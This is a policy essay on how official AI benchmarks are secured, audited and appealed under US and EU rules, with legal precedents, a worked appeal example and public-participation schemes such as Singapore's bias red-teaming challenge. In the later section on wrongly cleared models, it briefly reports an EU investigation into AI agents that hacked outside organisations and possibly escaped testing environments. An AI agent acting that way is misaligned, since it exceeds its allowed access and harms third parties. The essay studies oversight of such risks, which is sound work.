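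The best reason for classifying a cyber test is that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges this even though it criticizes the order. If a published method showed that no item concerned water-treatment plants, a foreign intelligence service might decide to target them. This risk justifies hiding the items and the detailed list of what the test covers, but not the total scores.

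The American and British testing bodies have shown that they can explain what a cyber test result means without publishing instructions for an attack. NIST reports that in their assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, called TLO, in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. NIST also explains that the simulated network has no active defenders, doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route in.

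The report gives the number of attempts, so outsiders can also see how uncertain the result is. With one success in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Nobody outside the government can do this calculation for a covered frontier model.

None of these reasons obviously justifies hiding the entire framework. A few passages on how the government stores unreleased models might help a thief, and officials could black those out. The government says it can't separate out any part for release.

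### What secrecy makes worse

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Even SWE-bench Verified, which was public, had faults in about 16 percent of its items. Suppose the same share of tasks in the classified benchmark were broken. A model that could do 70 percent of the tasks if none were broken would score about 59 percent (0.70 × 0.84) and fall below a threshold of 60 percent. A few people with security clearances might notice the problem, but they would have far less help than the developers of a public test.

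Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. Suppose two companies' models both score 62 and officials designate only one company. The undesignated company's rivals would soon complain if the scores and threshold were public, but if these are secret, even the designated company may not know it was treated worse.

The same applies to choosing trusted partners, since a bank with early access to a powerful model can fix its software before a competitor can. Allen (2026) makes this argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, and points out that the administration has retaliated against an AI company before. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This doesn't show that officials have designated models unfairly, but secrecy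 also prevents officials who have acted fairly from proving it.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. If the NSA wants access to "all" models, it also has a reason to set the threshold low, because it can ask for early access to each model it designates.

The order provides some protection because three agencies develop the benchmark and the director must consult others before deciding, but all of them work for the same president. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do this work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

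### Checking a test without publishing it

The federation proposes a way to check the benchmark without declassifying it. The Department of Defense would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cybersecurity experts, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so AI developers don't fund them. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital or a power company could see whether it qualifies.

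It concedes that adding an assessor takes time and money. The delay would matter most if the assessors reviewed every model, since the government has only 30 days. They could avoid most of the delay by reviewing the benchmark itself once or twice a year instead.

The assessors could also give the public an upper limit on the share of faulty items without revealing any of them. If they checked 60 items chosen at random and found no mistakes, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of all the items are faulty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). But because the Department of Defense funds these centres and the NSA is part of that department, the assessors would be a poor check on political favouritism, though a good one on technical errors. Congress could send its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office, but Hickok notes that the order gives them no role and requires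 no unclassified summary for Congress.

For less dangerous subjects, an agency can publish its method and keep only the test items secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, comes close to this design. It grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), but NIST has announced which subjects the first phase covers (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). If an agency publishes the scoring rule and a few sample items, outsiders can judge whether the test measures the right thing. They still can't check the answer key, so this design works best when some reviewers are allowed to check it.

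Officials could also prove that they hadn't moved a secret threshold to suit a particular company. Before testing a model, they would put the threshold in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, but changing even one character produces a different code. A court or a cleared reviewer who later saw the file could recalculate the code to confirm that the threshold hadn't changed. The file would need to include a long random number, or anyone could find the threshold by hashing every score from 0 to 100.

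An agency can publish test items after it stops using them. In May 2026 the American testing centre planned to release its PortBench evaluation and a fuller account of its scoring method, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). Once the items are public, anyone can check the answer key and rerun old models on them. But the agency then has to pay for new items, and developers can train on the old ones to prepare for similar questions.

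Waiting also makes test items safer to release in some subjects than in others. A software flaw is much less useful to criminals once most users have installed the fix, so officials could release many hacking items after a year or two. Instructions for making a virus more contagious stay dangerous for much longer, so items on that subject may have to remain secret indefinitely, and cleared reviewers may be the only outsiders who ever check them.

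## Answering for a test and appealing against its result

A reviewer who is cleared to see a secret test and finds a broken item needs someone to report it to. Fixing the item does little for a developer, though, unless an official also reopens the decision that relied on it, and fixing tests and reopening decisions are often the responsibility of different organisations. Suppose pharmacists write the health ministry's benchmark, a private laboratory runs it, and the ministry removes a chatbot from its recommended list for scoring 88 percent. The chatbot's maker may want an explanation, a correction if the score is wrong, and compensation for lost sales.

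The ministry owes the explanation because it made the decision. It can explain why the threshold is 90 percent but may not know why a sensible-looking warning counts as wrong on item 47. Its contracts with the pharmacists and the laboratory should therefore require them to supply their reasons for as long as the ministry relies on the test. Otherwise, they have no duty to reply once their contracts end.

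Who has to correct a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. The pharmacists have to fix a wrong answer key and the laboratory has to fix faulty marking, but only the ministry can put the chatbot back on the list.

Compensation is the hardest to assign. The AI Office's contract for weapons tests has a budget of €1.8 million, far less than a leading developer would lose if its model were off the market for a month. A small contractor that had to cover such a loss would probably stop writing tests. If only developers could sue it, the contractor would also have a reason to avoid finding anything dangerous. The authority should therefore bear the cost of honest mistakes, since it chose to rely on the test. It can require a careless contractor to redo the work unpaid and deny it the next contract.

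### The European procedure

The American framework for covered frontier models has no published appeal rules. The EU's appeal rules are in the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which governs how the Commission tests general-purpose models and fines their developers (legally, "providers").

An investigation usually starts with a request for documents. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Before the Office tests a model, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

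**Access.** The Commission's request must include its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Testers can demand code, weights and staff-level access, and may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, because a developer could otherwise frustrate a test of 10,000 prompts by answering one a minute.

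The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel, whose independent specialists advise the AI Office. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the Commission has hired the expert before. It must also check at least the previous 12 months for contracts with the developer under investigation or any other provider, so recent work for a rival should get as much scrutiny as recent work for the developer. But the Commission only has to consider these ties. They don't automatically disqualify an expert, and it could ignore a contract that ended 14 months ago.

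These checks apply to experts appointed to carry out an evaluation. They do not seem to cover a contractor that only wrote the test items, although its conflicts of interest could affect the result just as much.

**Objecting to an expert.** A developer can send "reasoned observations" arguing that an expert lacks the required independence or competence. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. A developer will struggle to meet that standard because it rarely sees an expert's client list. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not pause the tests in the meantime. In referring to these observations, the clause on ending an appointment mistakenly cites a paragraph about confidentiality.

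If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the European Commission can request safety measures. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the Commission's page *Article 93*. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The European Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, such as failing to assess risks properly or refusing access, so a high score on a test of dangerous abilities isn't an offence. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's page *Article 101*. In a case about such a breach, the test result is evidence, and the developer can dispute what it proves.

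**Answering the findings.** Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer in writing. The March 2026 draft allowed 14, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The Commission may extend the deadline on request and may ignore anything that arrives late.

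Twenty-one days is about 15 working days. The EU's Code of Practice says evaluators need at least 20 working days for most methods, so a developer given only the minimum 21 days couldn't properly repeat the test before answering. It could check individual test items if it had them.

The Commission can take interim measures before opening formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. These measures can keep a model off the market. The regulation doesn't describe a hearing for them, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that Article 94 of the Act gives developers some general procedural rights where the specific rules leave gaps. Those rights come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product safety checks. An authority must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten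 working days for a reply. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

**Going to court.** The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals may end up paying more. The Commission's other decisions under the Act are also open to review, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. For those, EU judges mainly check legality and usually defer to the Commission on complex technical assessments unless it has made an obvious error. Suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision. A developer with a complaint about item 47 therefore needs to win it before the case reaches a judge.

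The dispute may also concern an old test. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for access restart that period, but the total can't exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. The regulation doesn't require testers to keep the test items and marked answers for that long, although nobody could check the score without them.

### Whether the developer can see the items

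The regulation never mentions test items, so a developer has to rely on its general right to see the Commission's file. This right begins only once the preliminary findings arrive. The developer then receives every document the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out.

The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get the whole file without redactions, provided that they aren't employed by the developer and don't pass on what they read. If the file contains the test items, an outside chemist could discover that the answer key for item 112 is wrong and tell the Commission, without revealing the question to engineers who might train a model on it. This is a sensible compromise between letting the developer defend itself fairly and keeping the test secure.

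But the Commission has several ways to refuse. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the supplier more than it would help the defence. A contractor that would have to replace 300 leaked test items could plausibly claim such harm. The right also excludes the Commission's internal documents, which might include a test the Commission owns. The Commission can also give everyone redacted documents to avoid too much delay or administrative work.

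The Commission can make the developer switch off logging, so the developer may have no record of its own. It would then know its score but not the questions, and a court would have to decide whether it could defend itself. The simplest fix would be to guarantee that an outside expert can see each disputed item, the model's answer and the mark. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft rules from October 2026 also give only outside advisers access to the file. Those rules cover AI systems under the Commission's direct supervision, such as those inside large online platforms.

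### Older disputes about tests

American courts have heard challenges to tests for more than 50 years. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black workers at a power station in North Carolina challenged the tests they had to pass to get better jobs. Until 1965 the company had openly kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new applicants for the better departments to pass two commercial aptitude tests. It later let existing workers without a high-school diploma transfer if they passed the same tests. The passing scores were around the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

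The company had never checked whether the tests predicted performance in these jobs. White workers hired before the requirements existed did the work well without a diploma. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a test that disproportionately excludes Black applicants is illegal unless the employer can show that it relates to the job. This applies even if the employer meant no harm.

Four federal agencies turned this principle into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The 80 percent rule of thumb that Asenion used in Singapore comes from these guidelines. If a test screens out one group much more often than another, the employer needs evidence that the test is valid and can't rely on the publisher's reputation, even if it bought the test from a contractor. Governments that adopt AI benchmarks could reasonably accept the same duty to justify them.

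Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, which appear to be the Uniform Guidelines. Withdrawing them wouldn't overturn the rule from *Griggs*, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

*Griggs* protects people from discrimination, and a language model isn't a member of a protected group. Employers can also compare test scores with job performance. A regulator can run uplift studies, but it has no similar record of attacks to compare with scores on a weapons test, so it could seldom produce the evidence that the Court demanded of Duke Power.

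*Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981) was about a literacy and arithmetic test that Florida students had to pass to get a high-school diploma. After three rounds, about 20 percent of Black seniors had failed, compared with about 2 percent of white seniors. Many of the Black students had begun their schooling under segregation. The federal appeals court held that Florida couldn't withhold diplomas until it proved that the test covered what its schools actually taught. It also upheld a delay in the diploma requirement, partly because students had too little notice. Florida later surveyed its schools about what they taught, and the courts accepted the test.

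The decision supports giving developers notice of a threshold's consequences before they apply. But its main requirement, that students not be unfairly tested on things nobody had taught them, would be absurd for a test of dangerous abilities, because a regulator especially wants to discover abilities that a developer never meant its model to learn.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned teacher scores that the district bought from the software company SAS, which used students' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to the students' progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but SAS treated its code as a trade secret. Even the teachers' expert, who saw much more of the code than any teacher could, could not reproduce the scores.

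The judge rejected the claim that the ratings were too irrational to use. But he let the teachers go to trial on whether the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had explained that it couldn't correct one teacher's rating without rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

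A developer who wasn't allowed to see the test items could make a similar argument, and a court might find it easier to require that the score be checkable than to rule on whether a chemistry test is valid. Still, the teachers had a constitutional interest in their jobs that a company may not have in selling a particular model. Secrecy in the teachers' case also protected SAS's business, whereas keeping a weapons test secret may protect the public. The judge thought a school district that couldn't explain its formula should stop using it, which would leave the trade secret intact. But if a regulator stopped using its only weapons test, dangerous models might go unexamined.

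### When a test wrongly finds a model safe

The people who sued in these cases had been harmed by tests that counted against them. A test can also harm people by letting a dangerous model pass. Suppose the AI Office tests a model, misses its hacking ability and takes no action. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital. The developer had no reason to appeal against the test result, and the patients didn't know about it.

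| Who wants to complain | What they can do in the EU | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Answer the findings, then go to court | The Commission must hear it, and the court can cancel the decision |
| A company whose product uses the model | Complain to the Commission about a breach of the model rules | The Commission examines the complaint |
| Someone who works for or with the developer | Report a violation anonymously | The AI Office can ask follow-up questions |
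| The scientific panel | Issue an alert about a risk | The AI Office must decide whether to act |
| A patient | Complain about an AI system, but not a breach of the model rules | An authority considers the complaint |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, in the last row, is open to the public but excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers, including the duty to evaluate the riskiest models. A patient could still complain to a national authority about the hospital's own AI software. For anything more, the Commission's page *Recital 170* refers to remedies that already exist in EU and national law.

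Those remedies are uncertain. To challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, a patient would normally have to show that it affected her directly and individually, and here there may be no formal decision to challenge. To win damages from the Commission, she would have to prove a serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and that the breach, rather than the criminal, caused her injury. She may have a better claim against the company that supplied a faulty product. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends product liability to software, but it doesn't make the author of a test liable.

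In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice considered a claim over faulty breast implants against TÜV Rheinland, which had approved the quality system of a manufacturer that filled its implants with industrial silicone. The Court held that a body that approves such systems has no general duty to inspect the products themselves, though it must act on evidence that they may be unsafe. The Court left compensation largely to national law. A patient suing over an AI test would have an even weaker case, because the AI Office doesn't certify a model by testing it.

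Companies that build on a model, which the Act calls downstream providers, could report suspected breaches on patients' behalf. Since July 2026 they have had their own way to do this, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes. They must explain the suspected breach and give the Commission enough information to assess it. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before closing the case.

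But complainants have to give their names, and the developer can read the complaint when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A small company that depends on one developer's model may not want to accuse that developer of hiding a danger. The company could also lose its own product if the Commission withdrew the model.

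The scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, has less to lose because no member may have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence during their two-year term. A majority of members can issue an alert if they suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to deal with a complete alert within two weeks, but the Office may close it without taking action, and the panel has no right of appeal.

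Three panel members can also prompt a request for a hearing with outside groups, and the Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions. A hospital association might get its evidence to the panel this way, though it can't insist on a hearing. The panel also has a potential conflict of interest, because the Commission can hire a member to carry out an evaluation. The regulation protects that member's other panel work from conflicts, but doesn't expressly stop them from voting on an alert about a model they have tested.

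Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If the Commission opens proceedings, the developers will have the right to see the file and answer the findings, but the regulation gives neither right to the hacked organisations.

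Officials will therefore hear quickly from a developer whose model they wrongly flag, but may never hear from people harmed by a model they wrongly clear. Over time, this could lead them to set higher thresholds for flagging models and use less demanding tests. They could reduce the imbalance by publishing their reasons for taking no action and letting public-interest groups request a review. The EU already gives environmental groups this right for some of its decisions.

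### An appeal over twelve items

In a hypothetical case, an agency tests models with 300 questions about attacking industrial equipment. A model that scores 60 percent or more needs two months of outside testing before release. A model called Larch gets 186 right, or 62 percent, and its maker appeals. An outside expert who has seen the questions disputes 12 of the 186 that Larch got right.

| Items | Objection | Who must answer it | Result |
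|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The grading software gave credit for attacks that wouldn't work | The tester | Upheld, and the answers become wrong |
| 3 | The question has two defensible answers | The author | Upheld, and the item goes for every model |
| 2 | Any textbook contains the answer | The author and the agency | Rejected until the next version |
| 3 | Larch needed several of its ten attempts | The agency | Rejected, because the published rules allow ten |

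The two textbook items may be poor measures of how much a model helps an attacker. But that is an argument about what the test should cover, and dropping them only for Larch would give it an easier test than other models had. The agency should consider this argument when it revises the test and explain to the maker why it won't drop the items now.

After the four grading errors are corrected, Larch has 182 correct answers. Removing the three faulty items leaves 179 out of 297, or 60.3 percent, so the flag stands. If the agency had instead counted those items as wrong, Larch would have scored 179 out of 300, or 59.7 percent, and the flag would have been lifted. Removing them is fairer, because a faulty question doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The agency should still have published this rule before the test, because otherwise it could choose whichever version gave the result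 it wanted.

The correction also affects a rival model that scored 179 out of 300 and got all three faulty items wrong. Its score rises from 59.7 to 60.3 percent, so the agency now has to flag a company that took no part in the appeal. As in Houston, correcting one score changes another. The company should get its own chance to dispute items before the new result counts.

Larch's maker had no reason to look for mistakes in its favour, so the agency asks an independent reviewer to re-mark Larch's 114 answers that were marked wrong. The reviewer finds two attacks that would have worked, and Larch's score becomes 181 out of 297, or 60.9 percent. If the agency had checked only the disputed items, the appeal could not have raised the score.

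That is still so close to the threshold that sampling error could explain the difference. Suppose the agency's published rules call for another 300 held-out items in such cases, and Larch gets 171 of them right. Its combined score is 352 out of 597, or 59.0 percent, and the agency lifts the flag. The maker asks for compensation for the delay. The tester should re-mark the faulty answers at its own expense, but its four errors didn't cause the flag, because Larch would have scored 60.7 percent without them. The agency followed its published rules, so it probably owes the maker an explanation but no money. If someone later uses Larch to attack a power station, the people who lose their electricity will have no comparable way to appeal the decision to lift the flag.

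## How the public can take part

Making an official test involves several decisions, and the public is better suited to some than to others. The people who might lose their electricity couldn't have written the 300 questions about industrial equipment, but they could have had a say when the agency decided, before anyone tested Larch, that a score of 60 percent should delay a model's release.

| Decision | Who should lead | What others can add |
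|---|---|---|
| Which harms to test for | A public panel or elected officials | Specialists explain which harms are possible |
| How to define each harm | Specialists together with the people affected | Lawyers check the definition against the law |
| What the items say | Specialists | Users describe realistic situations |
| How to grade answers | Specialists for facts, a mixed group for contested answers | Statisticians check how often graders agree |
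| Where to set the threshold | A public panel or elected officials | Statisticians work out what each threshold would do |
| When to retire the test | Statisticians, by a date fixed in advance | Anyone can report that the test has become outdated |

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen adults vote on a multiple-choice question about how to keep a virus alive in storage. Fifty know the answer. Of the rest, 400 pick the same plausible wrong answer, and 550 spread their votes evenly over the other three options, including the right one. That wrong answer wins, with 400 votes to about 233 for the right one. Choosing a more representative thousand wouldn't help, because the voters lack knowledge that a few virologists have.

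Setting the threshold, however, takes more than expertise. In the earlier example of 100 models, lowering it from 53 to 45 caught one more hazardous model and flagged 19 more harmless ones. A virologist can explain how bad an outbreak would be, but she can't tell from her training whether catching that one model is worth delaying the 19 harmless ones. She may also have an interest in the answer, since she might use one of the delayed models in her research. Other people share the danger and have as much right as she does to decide how much of it to accept.

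### Asking for written comments

The easiest way to involve outsiders is to publish a draft and invite comments, as IMDA did with its Starter Kit. According to The Straits Times, the consultation ran for four weeks, until 25 June 2025, and people could reply by e-mail. FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications* describes it as a request for "industry views". IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies and held workshops with industry.

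The kit grew from seven baseline tests at the time of the consultation to ten core benchmarks in version 1.0. IMDA had already planned to add tests, so the comments may have affected which ones it added more than how many. It made sense to ask companies whether the instructions work, because they have to follow them. Companies know less about what a traveller at Changi Airport would find offensive or how a rejected job applicant would define bias.

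The European Commission heard from a wider range of groups about its draft rules for testing general-purpose models and fining their developers, which were open for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS. Two industry associations, CCIA Europe (2026) and BSA (2026), replied. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, replied in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Actuaries, who use these models in insurance and pensions, replied in the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026).

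Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the draft, which makes it possible to compare some of the requests with the final regulation:

| Request | Who made it | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, instead of 14 days | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days |
| A way for developers to object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Yes, but the developer needs very strong proof |
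| A say for developers in how they send live data | CCIA Europe | The Commission may invite suggestions |
| Declarations of interest from experts | Uuk | Yes |
| No power to switch off logs of the testers' access | CCIA Europe; the Actuarial Association of Europe wanted it narrowed | The Commission keeps the power |
| No interim measures | CCIA Europe | The Commission keeps the power |
| Published summaries of test results | Uuk | No such duty |
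| A way for civil society to submit evidence during proceedings | Uuk | No such right |

The consultation seems to have changed the text, since several additions closely match requests. But the European Commission doesn't explain the changes in the regulation, and a committee of member states also gave an opinion on it, so some of the changes may have come from governments. The Commission kept the powers over logging and interim measures, but Uuk had supported both, so it didn't simply ignore people.

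Developers gained more time and some influence over who tests them, while the public gained better checks on the experts but no right to see their findings. The Commission did not have to accept any of the requests or explain its rejections.

### Drafting with a thousand participants

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models involved far more people over a much longer period. The European Commission received almost 430 replies to an initial consultation, according to its *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*. From September 2024, 13 independent experts wrote successive drafts and discussed them in four working groups with about 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and governments. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice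 published*.

A thousand people can't have much of a conversation. If they split evenly into four groups that each met for two hours, each person would have about 29 seconds to speak, so the organisers used polls and written questions. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports a complaint by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that civil society and smaller organisations could often respond only with emojis on an online platform.

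The campaigners also objected that large technology companies had better access to the drafting. The European Commission held separate workshops for model developers, which it announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and offered others to member states. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

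IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argued that the group of experts leaned too heavily towards academics, and that developers deserved a more prominent role because they know the technology and would have to follow the Code. Those are good reasons to ask developers whether a testing method is practical, but poor reasons to give them extra influence over which dangers they have to test for.

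In the third draft, the experts moved child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights from the list of dangers to an appendix of voluntary measures. Civil society groups protested against this in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Deciding which harms count is the kind of choice that suits the public best, but 13 appointed experts made it.

People with opposing interests largely agree on the direction of the changes to the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* that industry weakened the text. Google, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, welcomes a final version closer to Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the first. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, told IAPP for *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*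 that developers had "obtained important concessions", though he also credited legislators with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Their agreement makes it likely that the Code moved towards the developers' position, but it doesn't prove that the workshops were the reason. Euronews reported that the US government was also pressing the Commission.

The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The European Ombudsman reports that when a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempted some developers from reporting energy use, the Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it. Since the participants couldn't insist on changes either, the 13 unelected experts who drafted the Code had a great deal of authority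 over it.

### Recruiting people to look for failures

Participants in Singapore's first AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge did some of the testing themselves. IMDA ran the challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, to find out how language models stereotype people in Asia. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine countries to test four models in person. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

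Before the testing, the 54 specialists discussed and voted on which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. The organisers started from the categories in BBQ, a social-bias benchmark by American experts, but the participants changed the list. India's group ranked caste first, though BBQ doesn't cover it. Vietnam's group pointed out that people there tend to be prejudiced against the young rather than the old. The revised list guided what the organisers tested.

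However, no country's group placed disability or sexual orientation among its top three, and neither got its own category in the challenge. The groups may have been right about what was most common, but a vote on priorities tends to leave out harms that affect few people, even if they are severe. Specialists in a country's culture also may not know what problems its disabled residents face.

Participants wrote ordinary requests rather than trick questions and flagged any answer that seemed biased. One asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave them Chinese, Indian and Malay names respectively, matching local stereotypes that a tester in California could easily have missed.

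Trained graders then accepted or rejected each flag:

| Part of the challenge | Flagged answers | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

Models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, as IMDA tentatively infers from the gap between the first two rows, but these percentages are poor evidence for it. They exclude answers that nobody flagged, so they measure how often graders agreed with participants, not how often models gave biased answers. The graders also differed. Staff connected with IMDA marked the English answers, while each country had its own grader for the regional language, who may have been quicker to recognise an insult or more inclined to agree with compatriots.

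Some disagreements were about what counts as bias. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged this as too narrow. IMDA thought the answer might be reasonable, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Several graders wanted a sliding scale instead of a choice between harmful and not harmful. A scale would record their doubts, but someone would still have to decide which point on it counts as a failure.

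IMDA plans to turn the results into benchmarks, so the participants may end up supplying items for official tests, but it hasn't promised to adopt their judgements. In 2026 it held another challenge on data leakage, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American pilot, which Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in late 2024, as the first AI red-teaming event open to every resident of a country. People who volunteer for such an event are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours are. That doesn't matter much for finding faults, since a fault is real whoever finds it, but it would matter if the organisers used the volunteers' opinions to decide which faults the public cares about most.

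### Polling a representative sample

An agency that wants to know what the public thinks has to choose participants instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, tried this in 2023 with a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, so the constitution works rather like an answer key. The experiment replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

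*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant. The participants cast 38,252 votes.

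Software sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. Instead of ranking statements by overall support, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller agree with a statement, it has 80 percent support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 80 percent of each group agrees with has the same overall support but scores 0.64. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85 percent in each.

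*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this, because a smaller group can block a statement it dislikes. But it only protects minorities who vote alike often enough for the software to group them together. Blind people, for instance, might be spread across both groups and lose a vote on something that matters mainly to them. In this case, though, the public's list emphasized accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic's did.

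About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list had more about objectivity and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which list they used as a constitution. The model with the public's list showed less bias in all nine BBQ categories, and the two models scored 72.3 and 72.4 percent on MMLU. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model gave evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

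So public input produced a different constitution and a somewhat different model, with no obvious loss of ability. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure how closely either model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also noted. The researchers made many choices themselves, too. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, seven based on Anthropic's list, and removed the suggestion that an AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do that. An AI agent with internet access could, so a panel today should be allowed to discuss that suggestion.

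The experiment didn't require Anthropic to use the public's list in its products, and it didn't produce an official test. A government could use the same method to choose which harms to test for, or to settle a contested answer key like the one for the contraception item.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved into evaluation. It says its Global Dialogues ask thousands of people around the world how AI affects them, partly to inform benchmarks. It has also built Weval, a free platform where people write their own tests. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the example of doctors and teachers who want to check whether a model would work in their own clinic or classroom. According to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, each test comes with prompts, a marking rubric and a way to validate it, and early subjects included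 mental health and regional law.

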